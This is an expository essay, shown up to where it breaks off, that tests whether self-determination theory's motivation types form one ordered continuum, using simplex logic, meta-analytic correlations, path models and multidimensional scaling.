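# Is the relative autonomy continuum one ordered dimension?

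## The regulations and the claim that they form a line

Self-determination theory (SDT) is a theory of human motivation that the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan have developed since the 1970s. They started with intrinsic motivation, which means doing something because the activity itself is interesting or enjoyable, and with the conditions that foster or undermine it. *We Know This Much is (Meta-Analytically) True* (Ryan, Duineveld and colleagues, 2022) describes how the theory grew into six overlapping "mini-theories", which also cover well-being, life goals and close relationships. One of the six, organismic integration theory, deals with the things people do for reasons other than enjoyment. It includes the claim that reasons for acting form a line, from those that feel like compulsion to those that a person has made her own.

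Deci and Ryan argued against treating motivation only as an amount. A student can work hard at her homework out of curiosity, or just as hard to win a parent's approval. Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, call the student who wants approval extrinsically motivated, because she works for an outcome separate from the work. But they think that category is far too broad, because it includes both a student who does his homework only because he fears his parents' sanctions and one who does hers because she believes it is valuable for her chosen career. Both are extrinsically motivated, but only the second endorses what she is doing rather than merely complying.

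Ryan and Deci explain the difference by internalization, the process by which a person takes over a rule or value that first came from outside. People need some outside prompt to start tasks that nobody enjoys. In Ryan and Deci's account, they take up such tasks because others they feel connected to value them, and do so more readily if they feel able to carry them out. To make the value fully their own, they must also grasp its worth for themselves, and pressure hinders this. In *Facilitating Internalization*, Deci, Eghrari and colleagues (1994) tested these ideas with an uninteresting activity. A meaningful rationale, combined with support for autonomy and a sense of connection, promoted internalization. Controlling conditions produced less internalization, and it tended to be shallow, with people obeying the rule without accepting it.

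### Why a student studies

Suppose a student is revising for a chemistry exam. SDT researchers use the word "regulation" for a type of reason she might have.

Under external regulation, she revises to gain a reward or avoid a punishment from other people. For example, her parents will take away her phone if she fails. The Academic Self-Regulation Questionnaire, a form for schoolchildren in the Center for Self-Determination Theory's *The Self-Regulation Questionnaires* (2022), includes the item "Because I'll get in trouble if I don't" for this type of regulation. Under introjected regulation, she revises to avoid guilt or shame, or to feel pride, even if nobody else is watching ("Because I will feel bad about myself if I don't do it"). Under identified regulation, she considers the activity or its result important ("Because I want to understand the subject"). She might want to be a nurse,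 for example, and think nurses should know some chemistry.

With integrated regulation, studying for the exam also fits her other values and her sense of who she is. The children's form has no item for integrated regulation. In *Academic motivation scale revised*, Burgueño, Sicilia and colleagues (2017) adapted four such items for trainee teachers in Spain, one of which translates as "Because I consider it part of me."

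All four are extrinsic, since even the integrated student wants something beyond the chemistry. If she revises because she likes chemistry, her motivation is intrinsic ("Because it's fun"). If she sits in front of the book with no intention of studying, or no reason she can name, that is amotivation. An amotivation item in UC Santa Cruz's *Academic Motivation Scale (AMS)* reads "I don't know; I can't understand what I am doing in school." Researchers often reduce the list to two groups: controlled motivation (external and introjected) and autonomous motivation (identified, integrated and intrinsic).

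Guilt counts as control even though it is the student's own. The reasoning depends on perceived locus of causality, which is whether an act feels caused by oneself or from outside. Fritz Heider introduced the idea in 1958, mainly to describe how people explain one another's behaviour. Ten years later Richard deCharms used it to divide intentional acts into those in which a person feels like an "origin" and those in which she feels like a "pawn". Both men placed the boundary between inside and outside roughly at the boundary of the person. Ryan and Connell (1989), in *Perceived Locus of Causality and Internalization*, the article that first proposed the continuum, moved that boundary inward. An observer sees only whether there is outside pressure, but a student can feel pushed around by her own shame even when she is alone. Ryan and Connell therefore draw the line around the self, the centre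 from which she experiences herself as acting, which places shame inside the person but outside the self.

The word "perceived" is meant literally. Ryan and Connell studied the reasons people are willing to endorse for their behaviour, which they distinguished sharply from its actual causes. They also warned that introjection is especially likely to distort what people report. A student who revises out of shame may sincerely tell a researcher that she values chemistry.

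### From reasons to scores

To build the first questionnaire, Ryan and Connell asked teachers which behaviours mattered at school, then asked children why they did these things ("my teacher would yell at me if I didn't"). They started with seven levels of reason for schoolwork and settled on four because four gave better measurements and a simpler account, so the number of types was partly a practical choice.

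The standard form now has 32 reasons, arranged under four questions such as "Why do I do my homework?" Children rate each reason from "not at all true" (1) to "very true" (4). The items for each regulation make up a subscale, and a child's score on it is the average of her ratings. At this stage, each child has four separate scores and no overall score for motivation.

Almost every test of the continuum uses correlations between such numbers. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two things rise and fall together across people. Among 355 children Ryan and Connell surveyed, those who did their homework because they wanted to learn also tended to do it because it was fun (a correlation of .41). Those who did it because the teacher would yell were slightly less likely than others to call it fun (−.16). By an old convention, .10 is small, .30 medium and .50 large, though Ryan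 and colleagues point to newer work that treats .20 as medium and .30 as large.

A latent factor is an unobserved quantity that researchers assume in order to explain why answers to several items correlate. For example, children who agree with the item about shame also tend to agree with the item about feeling bad, and an underlying tendency toward introjection would explain why. Factor analysis estimates how many latent factors are needed to explain the correlations in a set of answers. In *Development and Validation of an Arabic Version of Academic Self-Regulation Questionnaire*, Yousef and Ayyoub (2026) gave the form to 526 students in Grades 7–9. They found four factors in one half of the sample and confirmed them in the other half. This is fairly good evidence that students can tell the four kinds of reason apart. It isn't evidence for or against the claim that the four form a line,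 because separable factors can have any arrangement or none.

Other researchers have since written questionnaires for other parts of life. Howard, Gagné and Bureau survey the main ones in *Testing a Continuum Structure of Self-Determined Motivation*. These questionnaires differ in which types of motivation they cover.

| Domain | Questionnaire | Types it lacks | Sample item |
|---|---|---|---|
| School | Academic Self-Regulation Questionnaire | Integrated, amotivation | "Because that's the rule" (external) |
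| School | Academic Motivation Scale | Integrated | "To show myself that I am an intelligent person" (introjected) |
| Work | Multidimensional Work Motivation Scale | Integrated | "Because the work I do is interesting" (intrinsic) |
| Sport | Behavioral Regulation in Sport Questionnaire | None | "Because it's an opportunity to just be who I am" (integrated) |
| Exercise | Behavioral Regulation in Exercise Questionnaire | Integrated, amotivation | "I feel ashamed when I miss an exercise session" (introjected) |

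Some of the gaps follow from the theory. The Center for Self-Determination Theory leaves integrated regulation out of children's forms because children and adolescents have rarely integrated anything so fully. It leaves intrinsic motivation out of forms about behaviors such as giving up smoking because people don't do them for enjoyment. Other gaps exist because the items are hard to write. Howard and colleagues report that test-makers have struggled to word integrated items that people answer differently from identified and intrinsic ones.

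Questionnaires can also use the same label for different content. In the children's form, external regulation is mostly about rules and getting into trouble. In the Academic Motivation Scale, it is about money and prestige, with items like "In order to have a better salary later on", which a student could easily give as a considered life goal. "Because I want to learn new things" is an identified item in the children's form, while the pleasure of learning new things is intrinsic in the Academic Motivation Scale. An order found with one questionnaire is therefore an order of that questionnaire's subscales, and showing that it is an order of reasons requires agreement across several questionnaires.

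### What the claim is

The claim is that the types have a fixed order, called the relative autonomy continuum, which runs from least to most self-determined: amotivation, external, introjected, identified, integrated, intrinsic. The order specifies which types are adjacent but not how far apart they are. Ryan and Connell expected the order to apply not everywhere but where people take over values or behaviour from others, as with schoolwork or keeping promises.

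Ryan and Deci reject the idea that the line is a series of developmental stages, although the word "internalization" and the order from punishment through guilt to conviction both suggest it. They hold that a person can take up an activity at any point on the line, and that her reason for doing it doesn't have to pass through the types in turn. The chemistry student might begin studying out of guilt or out of conviction. She might start for a reward and discover that she likes the subject, or lose her belief in it under a controlling teacher and go back to working only because she has to. Ryan and Deci do accept that people's reasons become more internal with age on average.

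The student doesn't have to occupy one point on the line. She can want to be a nurse, dread her parents' reaction and rather enjoy chemistry in the same evening. Ryan, Deci and colleagues, in *Building a Science of Motivated Persons*, say that motives mostly occur together in this way. The first data, from Ryan and Connell's three test samples, already suggested this. The average rating, out of 4, was 3.23 for identified reasons, 2.85 for external, 2.71 for introjected and 2.32 for intrinsic. Introjected and identified scores also rose together in all three samples, which is hard to explain if the averages came from separate groups of children who each favoured one kind of reason. The line primarily orders types of motivation, and placing people on it takes a further step.

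Researchers disagree about whether forming a line implies that the types differ only in degree. Ryan and Connell borrowed their model of an ordered set from the statistician Louis Guttman, and they took it to mean that the things in such a set "differ both in kind and degree". Howard and colleagues cite the same work by Guttman but conclude that his model rules out differences in kind. SDT's founders, Ryan and Deci, have kept the first reading. They and their colleagues hold that each type has its own causes and consequences, in addition to its place on the line.

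Some of Ryan and Connell's results suggest that the types of motivation differ in more than their degree of autonomy. Children also reported how they reacted to failure at school, and in every sample the tendency to respond with worry and self-reproach correlated most strongly with introjected reasons, which are in the middle of the line. If the types differed only in degree of autonomy, one would expect worry to rise or fall steadily from one end to the other. The simpler explanation for the peak in the middle is that acting out of shame is a distinct kind of motivation. A defender of the pure-degree view could say instead that worry peaks at moderate autonomy, which is possible but requires an extra assumption.

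### The two ends of the line

Internalization explains less of the continuum's order than the usual diagram suggests. It ranks only the extrinsic types of motivation, by whether a rule is entirely external, partly taken in, accepted, or integrated with everything else a person cares about. Ryan and Connell call intrinsic motivation "innate rather than internalized", and they added it to the school questionnaire because children kept telling them that schoolwork could be fun. Ryan and Deci put it at the far end of the continuum as the prototype of self-determined action, but they say that extrinsic reasons do not turn into intrinsic motivation as people internalize them. For example, a student for whom nursing has become part of who she is may still find chemistry dull.

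Amotivation has a similar problem at the other end. Ryan and Deci at one point describe internalization as a range that begins with amotivation, but the causes they list for amotivation are not valuing the activity, not feeling able to do it, and not expecting it to work. Only the first has much to do with whether the value is the person's own. A student may have completely internalized the importance of chemistry and still have given up on it because she is sure she'll fail.

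So the six-part line needs an assumption beyond internalization. It assumes that all six types can be ranked by the degree to which action comes from the self, with having no motive below obeying an order and enjoyment above conviction. That may be true, but it is a separate claim from the one about extrinsic reasons, and evidence for the middle of the line does not necessarily apply to the ends. Some researchers have proposed removing both end types from the line.

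Whether the types of regulation lie along one dimension determines whether one number can represent a person's motivation. Many studies reduce the subscales to a single score, most often the Relative Autonomy Index, which adds the autonomous subscales and subtracts the controlled ones. If the types do lie along one dimension, the chemistry student's score measures how far, on balance, her reasons for studying are her own, and it can be meaningfully compared with a classmate's. If they don't, the score mixes answers to several different questions, and two students with the same score may study for very different reasons.

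## The simplex pattern: what it requires and what the correlations show

If the types of regulation form a line, people who score high on one type should tend to score high on the types next to it, and this tendency should weaken as the types get farther apart. A correlation table with this property has a simplex pattern, a model Ryan and Connell borrowed from Guttman (1954). When the types are listed in order along both edges of the table, the correlations are largest next to the diagonal and get smaller with distance from it.

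### Order, products and a single factor

Arithmetic tests show how such a pattern can arise. Suppose one test requires only addition, a second requires addition and multiplication, and a third requires addition, multiplication and fractions. Scores on the first test will correlate more with scores on the second than with scores on the third, because the third depends on more skills that the first doesn't require.

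Researchers who look for a simplex in motivation may be testing any of three claims. The weakest is that correlations fall as types get farther apart on the continuum. External regulation should correlate more with introjected than with identified regulation, and more with identified regulation than with intrinsic motivation. The same pattern should hold starting from each of the other types. Four types give six correlations and six such comparisons. Under this claim, the correlations can fall quickly or slowly, and they can be negative.

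The product rule is much stricter. Suppose the skills that each arithmetic test adds are unrelated to the earlier ones. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the standard deviations (the spread) of the scores on the three tests. Any two tests share only the content of the simpler one, which gives these correlations:

r₁₂ = s₁/s₂  r₂₃ = s₂/s₃  r₁₃ = s₁/s₃

Therefore r₁₃ = r₁₂ × r₂₃. If the neighbouring tests correlate .8 and .7, the outer two must correlate .56. For motivation, this implies that external and identified regulation are related only through introjection. Among students with the same introjected score, external and identified scores should be unrelated.

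Other researchers ask whether one latent factor, such as degree of self-determination, explains every correlation in the table. Each type then has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between two types is the product of their loadings. This model conflicts with the simplex's product rule. Suppose external, introjected, identified and intrinsic had loadings of .3, .5, .7 and .9. External regulation would correlate .15 with introjected regulation, its neighbour, and .27 with intrinsic motivation at the far end, whereas in a simplex the correlation with the neighbour is higher. Graded loadings can give the right order if some of them are negative. Even then, a single factor and the product rule can both hold only if the middle types measure the factor perfectly, which no questionnaire does.

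The term "quasi-simplex" covers imperfect tables, but writers use it in two ways. The statistician Jöreskog, who built simplex models from random processes such as those in which each value depends only on the one before it, distinguished the perfect simplex from the quasi-simplex. In that tradition, a quasi-simplex is usually a perfect simplex with measurement error added. Howard and colleagues use the word for a table in which the order is predictable but the distances are uneven, and they point out that Ryan and Connell already thought of the continuum this way. Self-determination theory doesn't specify distances, so the claim about order is the only one of the three that it clearly requires.

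### The 1989 test

Ryan and Connell first gave 355 suburban children a list of 34 reasons for doing schoolwork. They looked for the simplex pattern in the answers and dropped eight reasons for which the answers varied too little or did not fit the pattern. They then gave the remaining 26 to new groups at an urban, a rural and a suburban school in upstate New York. The groups differed in size, income and ethnicity.

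| Pair | Steps apart | Urban (112 children) | Rural (450) | Suburban (156) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External, introjected | 1 | .34 | .54 | .35 |
| Introjected, identified | 1 | .53 | .56 | .46 |
| Identified, intrinsic | 1 | .46 | .47 | .51 |
| External, identified | 2 | .10 | .30 | −.13 |
| Introjected, intrinsic | 2 | .17 | .25 | .07 |
| External, intrinsic | 3 | .04 | .02 | −.30 |

All six comparisons go in the predicted direction in all three groups. Guttman wanted at least five variables for a true simplex, because he judged tables by eye and a small table can easily fit the pattern. Ryan and Connell had four, so they called their pattern "simplexlike". As a rough calculation, if every ranking of the correlations were equally likely, the required pattern would appear one time in 3 with three types, one time in 45 with four, and one time in 4,725 with five. Four types in one group of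 children are therefore only modest evidence, but the agreement of three groups makes the evidence considerably stronger.

Noise in the answers could create a false gradient, since it weakens correlations and affects some subscales more than others. Ryan and Connell corrected for this, and the order remained. In the suburban group, the correction changed the correlation between external and intrinsic reasons from −.30 to −.41.

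The dropped items are a bigger concern. Ryan and Connell removed reasons that didn't line up, so the result holds for a selected set of reasons, and children may have other reasons for doing schoolwork that belong nowhere on the line. Accidents of the group used to choose the items can't explain the result, because Ryan and Connell tested the items on other children.

Ryan and Connell also devised an "adjacency index", a single number for how well the correlations fit the pattern. They scored each pair of types for closeness, giving 3 to neighbours, 2 to types two steps apart, and 1 to external with intrinsic. They then correlated these scores with the squares of the observed correlations. Pooling the 18 correlations above reproduces their result of .79. Squaring .79 gives about .62, so closeness accounts for about 62% of the variation in the squared correlations.

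They squared the correlations because their test assumes that equal differences mean equal amounts, and raw correlations don't meet that assumption. The step from .1 to .2 adds much less shared variance than the step from .8 to .9. But squaring also removes the minus signs, so the suburban correlation of −.30 between external and intrinsic reasons becomes .09, just as +.30 would. That is larger than the squared correlation for either suburban pair two steps apart.

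Squaring the correlations weakened Ryan and Connell's case. Before squaring, neighbouring types correlate .47 on average, types two steps apart .13, and types three steps apart −.08, which is a clear gradient. After squaring, the averages are .23, .04 and .03, and the last two are barely distinguishable. Running the same calculation on the unsquared correlations raises the coefficient from .79 to .87. With other data, squaring could wrongly strengthen the case, because a strong negative correlation between neighbours would raise the index even though it contradicts the continuum.

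The index can also be high when there is no continuum. Suppose external and introjected regulation correlate .60, identified and intrinsic regulation also correlate .60, and every other correlation is zero. People's reasons would then form two unrelated clusters, but the index would still be .63. Chemolli and Gagné (2014), in *Evidence against the continuum structure underlying motivation measures derived from self-determination theory*, argue that the evidence for a continuum is weak. According to Howard and colleagues, Chemolli and Gagné applied the index to correlation tables from several samples that plainly differed in how well they followed a simplex, and it supported the continuum every time.

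Ryan and Connell repeated their study with prosocial behaviour, such as keeping a promise or not hitting someone. They left out intrinsic reasons, since it made no sense to ask whether a child keeps promises because it is fun. This left external, introjected and identified reasons, and they again kept the items that best showed the expected pattern. In four further groups, totalling 972 pupils, external and identified reasons correlated less with each other than either did with introjected reasons, which is all the simplex pattern requires of three types. The index was .74.

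Better evidence for the order comes from the types' correlations with other measures, which do not depend on comparing the subscales with one another. Susan Harter's measure of mastery motivation covers curiosity, a liking for challenge and a wish to work things out alone. Among the suburban children, it correlated −.41 with external reasons, .04 with introjected, .50 with identified and .54 with intrinsic, rising at each step along the continuum. Children's belief that they control their own results at school correlated .11, .30, .44 and .18 with the same four types, so the correlation was highest for identified reasons, not intrinsic ones.

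### Path models

Later researchers tested the product rule more directly. They drew a chain of arrows from amotivation through external, introjected and identified regulation to intrinsic motivation, and fixed every other arrow at zero. They then estimated the strengths of the four arrows and calculated the correlations these would produce. If distant types are related in ways the chain can't reproduce, the model needs an extra arrow.

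*Testing the Simplex Assumption Underlying the Sport Motivation Scale* (Li and Harmer, 1996) applied this method to a questionnaire about reasons for playing sport. *Putting the pieces together* (Howard, Gagne and Morin, 2020) reviews this result and later ones. The chain largely held in Li and Harmer's data, but the model needed an extra arrow between external regulation and intrinsic motivation for men, and between amotivation and intrinsic motivation for women. Two later studies found similar results but differed on whether extra arrows were necessary and where they should go.

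Reviewers have generally taken these results as support for a simplex, which is reasonable if "simplex" means only that neighbours are closely related. But under the product rule, there should be no direct link between the two ends of the chain.

In 2003 Chatzisarantis and colleagues pooled 21 published articles that had used Ryan and Connell's questionnaire in exercise, sport and physical education. They corrected the correlations for measurement and sampling error and fitted the same kind of simplex chain to them. As Howard and colleagues describe it, external, introjected and identified regulation fitted the chain in that order, but amotivation and intrinsic motivation did not behave as expected. Chatzisarantis and colleagues suggested that neither amotivation nor intrinsic motivation belongs on the continuum.

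Once both ends are gone, the chain makes only one testable prediction, that the correlation between external and identified regulation equals the product of their correlations with introjected regulation. Later data from Howard and colleagues' meta-analysis go against it. Across 27 samples in which participants answered this questionnaire about physical education, introjected regulation correlated .51 with both external and identified regulation. The predicted correlation between those two is therefore .26, but the observed correlation was −.26.

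More generally, a path model's good fit is weak evidence for a simplex, because data with a very different structure can fit the model too. Rogosa and Willett (1985), in *Satisfying a Simplex Structure is Simpler than it should be*, studied a table of covariances (correlations before standardization) for measurements taken on five occasions. They knew that the structure behind the numbers was very different from a simplex, yet the table looked like one and a simplex model fitted it excellently. Their example is about growth over time, but the same thing can happen with motivation, since many different processes make neighbouring measurements resemble each other.

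Howard and colleagues conclude from this work that such models will probably miss even extreme violations. This conclusion goes further than the example, in which one false model passed. Still, the models make few predictions that could fail. Five types have ten correlations, and fitting the chain uses four of them. That leaves six predictions, and each arrow a researcher adds after a poor fit removes one.

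### The pooled correlations

The largest body of data comes from the 2017 meta-analysis by Howard and colleagues. They searched for studies from 1989 to October 2016 that had used one of 13 established questionnaires, and asked 311 researchers for correlations missing from their articles. This yielded 4,111 correlations from 486 samples, covering more than 205,000 people. They corrected each correlation for measurement error, then averaged them using a method that allows the true correlation to differ between samples.

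| | Amotivation | External | Introjected | Identified | Integrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External | .510 | | | | |
| Introjected | .113 | .564 | | | |
| Identified | −.370 | .173 | .603 | | |
| Integrated | −.248 | .128 | .516 | .913 | |
| Intrinsic | −.477 | −.093 | .313 | .853 | .818 |

Elsewhere the manuscript gives slightly different values for three pairs: .600 for external with introjected, −.389 for amotivation with identified, and .854 for identified with intrinsic. These differences don't change any conclusion below.

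The order holds very well. Six types allow 20 comparisons between a nearer and a farther type, and 18 of them come out as predicted. Both exceptions involve integrated regulation, which hardly differs from identified regulation in these data. Intrinsic motivation correlates more strongly with identified regulation (.853) than with integrated regulation (.818), although integrated regulation is closer to it on the continuum. Amotivation correlates more negatively with identified than with integrated regulation. When integrated regulation is left out, all 12 remaining comparisons come out as predicted.

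Selective publication doesn't seem to explain this. The same five types fall in the same order in Howard and colleagues' data from 88 unpublished works, although some correlations are weaker. For example, external regulation and amotivation correlate at .54 in the published studies and .34 in the unpublished ones.

A subtler kind of selection may also have helped produce the pattern. Test-makers treat the simplex as a sign that a questionnaire works. Pelletier, Fortier and colleagues (1995) took a simplex pattern in the new Sport Motivation Scale as confirming both the continuum and the scale's validity. Alexe, Alexe and colleagues (2022), in *Validity and reliability evidence for the Behavioral Regulation in Sport Questionnaire*, likewise took the simplex among 596 Romanian professional athletes as support for the continuum. But one table of correlations can't independently confirm both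 a theory and the instrument used to test it. If questionnaires that fail to show the pattern are less likely to become established, a meta-analysis of established questionnaires will find it more often than it otherwise would. It is hard to know how large this effect is, but I doubt it could produce the whole pattern. It should still lower one's confidence somewhat.

In *The Construct Validity of the German Academic Self-regulation Questionnaire (SRQ-A)*, Kröner, Goussios and colleagues (2017) gave the German version of Ryan and Connell's questionnaire to 672 children aged 8 to 14. They reported the simplex pattern but could not reproduce the four factors that the subscales should measure. Subscales can evidently show this pattern even when it is unclear that they measure four different things.

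The product rule does much worse than the order. Leave out integrated regulation again, and every correlation between neighbours in the pooled table is positive. Products of positive numbers are positive, so by the product rule no two types should be negatively related. Yet amotivation correlates negatively with both identified regulation and intrinsic motivation, and external regulation correlates negatively with intrinsic motivation. For that last pair, the rule gives

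.564 × .603 × .853 = .29

and the observed value is −.09. The other distant pairs miss in the same direction. External with identified should be .34 and is .17. Introjected with intrinsic should be .51 and is .31. Amotivation with intrinsic should be .15 and is −.48.

Measurement error is not a good excuse, since Howard and colleagues had already corrected for it. One can also allow each subscale its own leftover error, as in Jöreskog's quasi-simplex. The errors cancel if the correlation between external and intrinsic is worked out from three other pairs:

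(external, identified) × (introjected, intrinsic) ÷ (introjected, identified) = .173 × .313 ÷ .603 = .09

This comes closer to the observed −.09, but the sign is still wrong.

Among people with equal introjected scores, those who report more external pressure tend to report less identification (a partial correlation of −.25). External and identified regulation thus seem somewhat opposed, and their shared link with introjection partly hides this. Self-determination theorists can accept this quite easily, because they hold that pressure hinders internalization. The path models required distant types to be related only through the types between them, but the theorists' claim about order does not.

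A single common factor fits no better. Take intrinsic, identified, introjected and external, and split them into two pairs. There are three ways to do this. If one factor explained all the correlations, multiplying the correlations of the two pairs would give the same answer each time, because each product would contain all four loadings once. The pooled table gives:

- (intrinsic, identified) × (introjected, external) = .853 × .564 = .48
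- (intrinsic, introjected) × (identified, external) = .313 × .173 = .05
- (intrinsic, external) × (identified, introjected) = −.093 × .603 = −.06

These products are far from equal. The errors of the subscales cancel here too, because each subscale appears once in every product. Ryan and Connell's own factor analysis agreed with this result. In their largest group, 450 rural children, they found two factors, one mostly of external items and the other mostly of intrinsic and identified items. Introjected items tended to load on both.

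The adjacency index for these four types in the pooled table is .79, the same as in 1989. The index reflects the order of the types but not the failure of the product rule or of the single factor. The types can also fall close to a line even when a table fails both of those tests, as Howard and colleagues found when they applied multidimensional scaling to the same correlations.

### How much the correlations vary

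An average over 486 samples can hide a lot of variation between them. Howard and colleagues measured this with I², the share of that variation that reflects real differences rather than chance. Researchers usually call anything above 75% considerable. I² ranged from 94.0% to 99.8% for the 15 pairs in the overall analysis.

With samples averaging over 400 people, I² can be high even when the real differences are small, so the actual spread of the correlations is more informative, and it is very wide. Howard and colleagues' estimates, converted back into correlations, imply that in about two-thirds of populations the correlation between external and identified regulation is between −.52 and .73. The corresponding range for external and introjected regulation is .11 to .86. Both ranges assume that the values are spread roughly normally, which may not be right. They overlap so much that external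 regulation could easily correlate more strongly with identified than with introjected regulation in a fair number of groups.

Howard and colleagues split the samples by area of life, questionnaire, country, level of schooling and whether people were students or employees, and also checked age and gender, but most of the variation remained unexplained. They conclude that the order is stable and that the distances between types vary for reasons they could not identify.

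But the choice of questionnaire matters. The last column of the table below gives the correlation between external regulation and intrinsic motivation that the product rule requires, calculated from each questionnaire's own correlations.

| Questionnaire | External with identified | External with intrinsic | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multidimensional Work Motivation Scale | .19 | .08 | .26 |
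| Academic Motivation Scale | .94 | .34 | .23 |
| Self-Regulation Questionnaire (physical education) | −.26 | −.35 | .25 |
| Behavioral Regulation in Exercise Questionnaire, version 2 | −.10 | −.23 | .22 |
| Behavioral Regulation in Sport Questionnaire | −.02 | −.32 | .11 |

The product rule fails within each questionnaire, so its failure in the pooled table isn't just a result of mixing them. The order mostly holds, with no exceptions in physical education and only a tie at work. The exercise questionnaire has one exception, where amotivation correlates more negatively with identified regulation (−.60) than with intrinsic motivation (−.49). The sport questionnaire has a smaller one, where introjected regulation correlates slightly more strongly with integrated regulation (.26) than with identified regulation (.23).

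The Academic Motivation Scale is the real exception to the simplex pattern. Across nine samples, external regulation correlates .94 with identified regulation, two steps away, but only .53 with introjected regulation, which is next to it. At .94, the external and identified subscales rank students almost identically. Introjected regulation also correlates more strongly with intrinsic motivation (.64) than with the adjacent identified regulation (.58), although the figures involving intrinsic motivation come from only three to six samples each. Even the adjacency index falls to .19 for these four types.

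The wording of the items is a likely cause. A student who cares about her future job will agree with this questionnaire's external items, on salary and prestige, and also with its identified items, which are largely about preparing for a career. If that explains the .94 correlation, the external subscale measures something other than feeling controlled, and the theory could survive with better items. But anyone who defends the theory this way has to accept that item wording may also help produce the correlations that fit it. External regulation may correlate negatively with enjoyment in physical education partly because the items there mention getting into trouble.

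Howard and colleagues acknowledge these exceptions. They also cite a study by Guay and colleagues of more than 5,000 high school and college students, in which one sample followed the expected order on the Academic Motivation Scale and the other followed it imperfectly. Howard and colleagues argue that some violations are bound to occur by chance, that they are "relatively rare", and that they are not strong evidence against the continuum by themselves.

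This answer is fair for a single odd sample, but not for the Academic Motivation Scale. Chance errors tend to cancel when researchers average over nine samples, yet the scale's violation of the order is still very large. It is also difficult to judge how rare violations are elsewhere, since the article reports average correlations rather than the number of samples in which the order broke.

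## Multidimensional scaling: a line or an arc

Multidimensional scaling turns a table of distances into a map that reproduces them as closely as possible. Towns along a railway would fall roughly on a line, while the towns of a whole country would need a flat map. The method can show whether the types of motivation fit on a line or need more than one dimension. It doesn't assume the product rule or a common factor, neither of which fits the pooled correlations from the 2017 meta-analysis.

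### Laying the types on a line

Correlations measure closeness, so researchers first convert them into distances. A simple way is to subtract each correlation from 1. Types that correlate perfectly are then 0 apart, unrelated types are 1 apart, and exact opposites are 2 apart. In the pooled table, introjected and external regulation correlate at .564, so they are .436 apart. Intrinsic motivation and amotivation correlate at −.477, so they are 1.477 apart. A computer then moves six points, one for each type, until the distances between them match the 15 distances calculated from the table as closely as possible.

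If the points have to stay on a line, the best positions, measured from intrinsic motivation, are these:

| Type | Position |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 0 |
| Identified | 0.18 |
| Integrated | 0.21 |
| Introjected | 0.64 |
| External | 1.05 |
| Amotivation | 1.51 |

Integrated regulation is slightly on the less autonomous side of identified regulation, the reverse of what the theory predicts. The other types follow the theoretical order at fairly even intervals, except that intrinsic and identified are close together. Howard and colleagues describe their own map in much the same way.

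These correlations can fit a line even though they fail the product rule, because distances on a line add up. The distances from external to introjected to identified to intrinsic are .436, .397 and .147, which total .98. That total corresponds to a correlation of .02 (1 − .98) between external regulation and intrinsic motivation. The observed correlation is −.09, and the product rule predicted .29. For amotivation and intrinsic motivation, addition predicts −.47, the product rule predicted .15, and the observed correlation is −.48.

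### What 99.75% describes

"Stress" is the mismatch between the map and the table. For each pair of types, let δ be the distance in the table and d the distance on the map. Then

normalized stress = Σ(δ − d)² / Σδ²

and Stress-I is its square root. Zero is a perfect fit. For the line, Howard and colleagues report a normalized stress of .00246 and a Stress-I of .0496. For a flat map, the figures are .00125 and .035.

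Howard and colleagues also quote the statistician Joseph Kruskal's rules of thumb for Stress-I, by which .025 is excellent, .05 good, .10 fair, and anything above .20 poor. The line's Stress-I of .0496 is therefore good, although they call the fit excellent. The smaller figure is far below .025 only because it is the square of .0496.

Howard and colleagues report that one dimension accounts for 99.75% of the dispersion, which is the same result in another form, since 1 − .00246 = .99754. They mention this figure when they suggest that a single motivation score may make practical sense, but it describes distances among six points on the map, none of which represents a person.

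The measure also has a generous baseline, because a map would score 0% only if all six points lay on top of each other. If the types had no order and every pair were equally far apart, the best line would still account for 78% of the dispersion. Howard and colleagues' line does much better than that, and they found that random data fit much worse too, so the order is real, but the 99.75% figure is not a percentage of anything about people.

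Principal component analysis comes closer to showing whether a single score can describe how people differ. It finds the weighted sum of the six scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. For the pooled table, this sum captures about 54% of the variation, and a second sum adds about 31%. A single score would therefore miss nearly half of the variation, even with ideal weights and no measurement error.

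The fit of the line also depends on how one converts correlations into distances. Another common choice is √(2(1 − r)), the geometric distance between two standardized variables, which makes small distances larger relative to big ones. With it, the six types keep the same order on the line, but Stress-I rises to about .22, a poor fit by Kruskal's standards.

Non-metric scaling doesn't require this choice because it uses only the ranking of the correlations. The pair with the highest correlation should be closest on the map, the next pair second closest, and so on. The two studies below used non-metric scaling and mapped individual questionnaire items, either alongside whole subscales or instead of them.

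### Israeli schoolchildren

In *Assessing the Experience of Autonomy in New Cultures and Contexts*, Roth, Assor and colleagues (2006) used smallest space analysis, a form of non-metric scaling. They asked 317 high school students and 697 elementary school pupils in Israel about their reasons for doing ordinary schoolwork. Another 417 elementary pupils answered about a class they had chosen, such as sports or handicrafts.

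The coefficient of alienation measures misfit on a scale from 0 to 1, and values below .20 count as good. The three maps had coefficients of .17, .07 and .13. On each map, straight lines could divide the items into four regions, in the order external, introjected, identified and intrinsic.

The clean borders are weaker evidence than they look, because Roth and colleagues dropped items that did not fit the continuum, such as introjected items that landed among the external ones. Each of the three groups started with 28 items, and they dropped seven, ten and eight, or 25 of 84 in total. Dropping these items was bound to make the borders somewhat cleaner, but it can't easily reverse the order of whole sets of items, so the order is better evidence than the borders.

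Two of the external items concerned conformity, such as doing classwork "because that's the rule". For ordinary schoolwork, they fell between the items about getting into trouble and the items about shame. Roth and colleagues suggest that obeying a rule may combine outside pressure with an inner sense of obligation. But in the chosen class, the conformity items were farther from the shame items than the items about getting into trouble were. Roth and colleagues suspect this was due to wording, because for that class the conformity items asked why children took part, while the other external items asked why they made an effort. If so, an item's position on the map depends partly on how its question begins.

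Roth and colleagues mapped their data in two dimensions so that a factor other than autonomy could appear, but they report that one dimension gave the same pattern.

### The semicircle

In *Evaluating the Dimensionality of the Relative Autonomy Continuum*, Sheldon, Osin and colleagues (2015) wanted a questionnaire that would work for any activity. They collected every item they could find, merged those that expressed the same idea, and ended up with 24 short reasons, four for each of six types of motivation. They left out integrated regulation and split introjection into a positive form (acting to feel proud) and a negative one (acting to avoid shame). They asked 965 students, in four samples from the University of Missouri and several Russian universities, either "Why did you choose this major?" or "Why do you go to class?"

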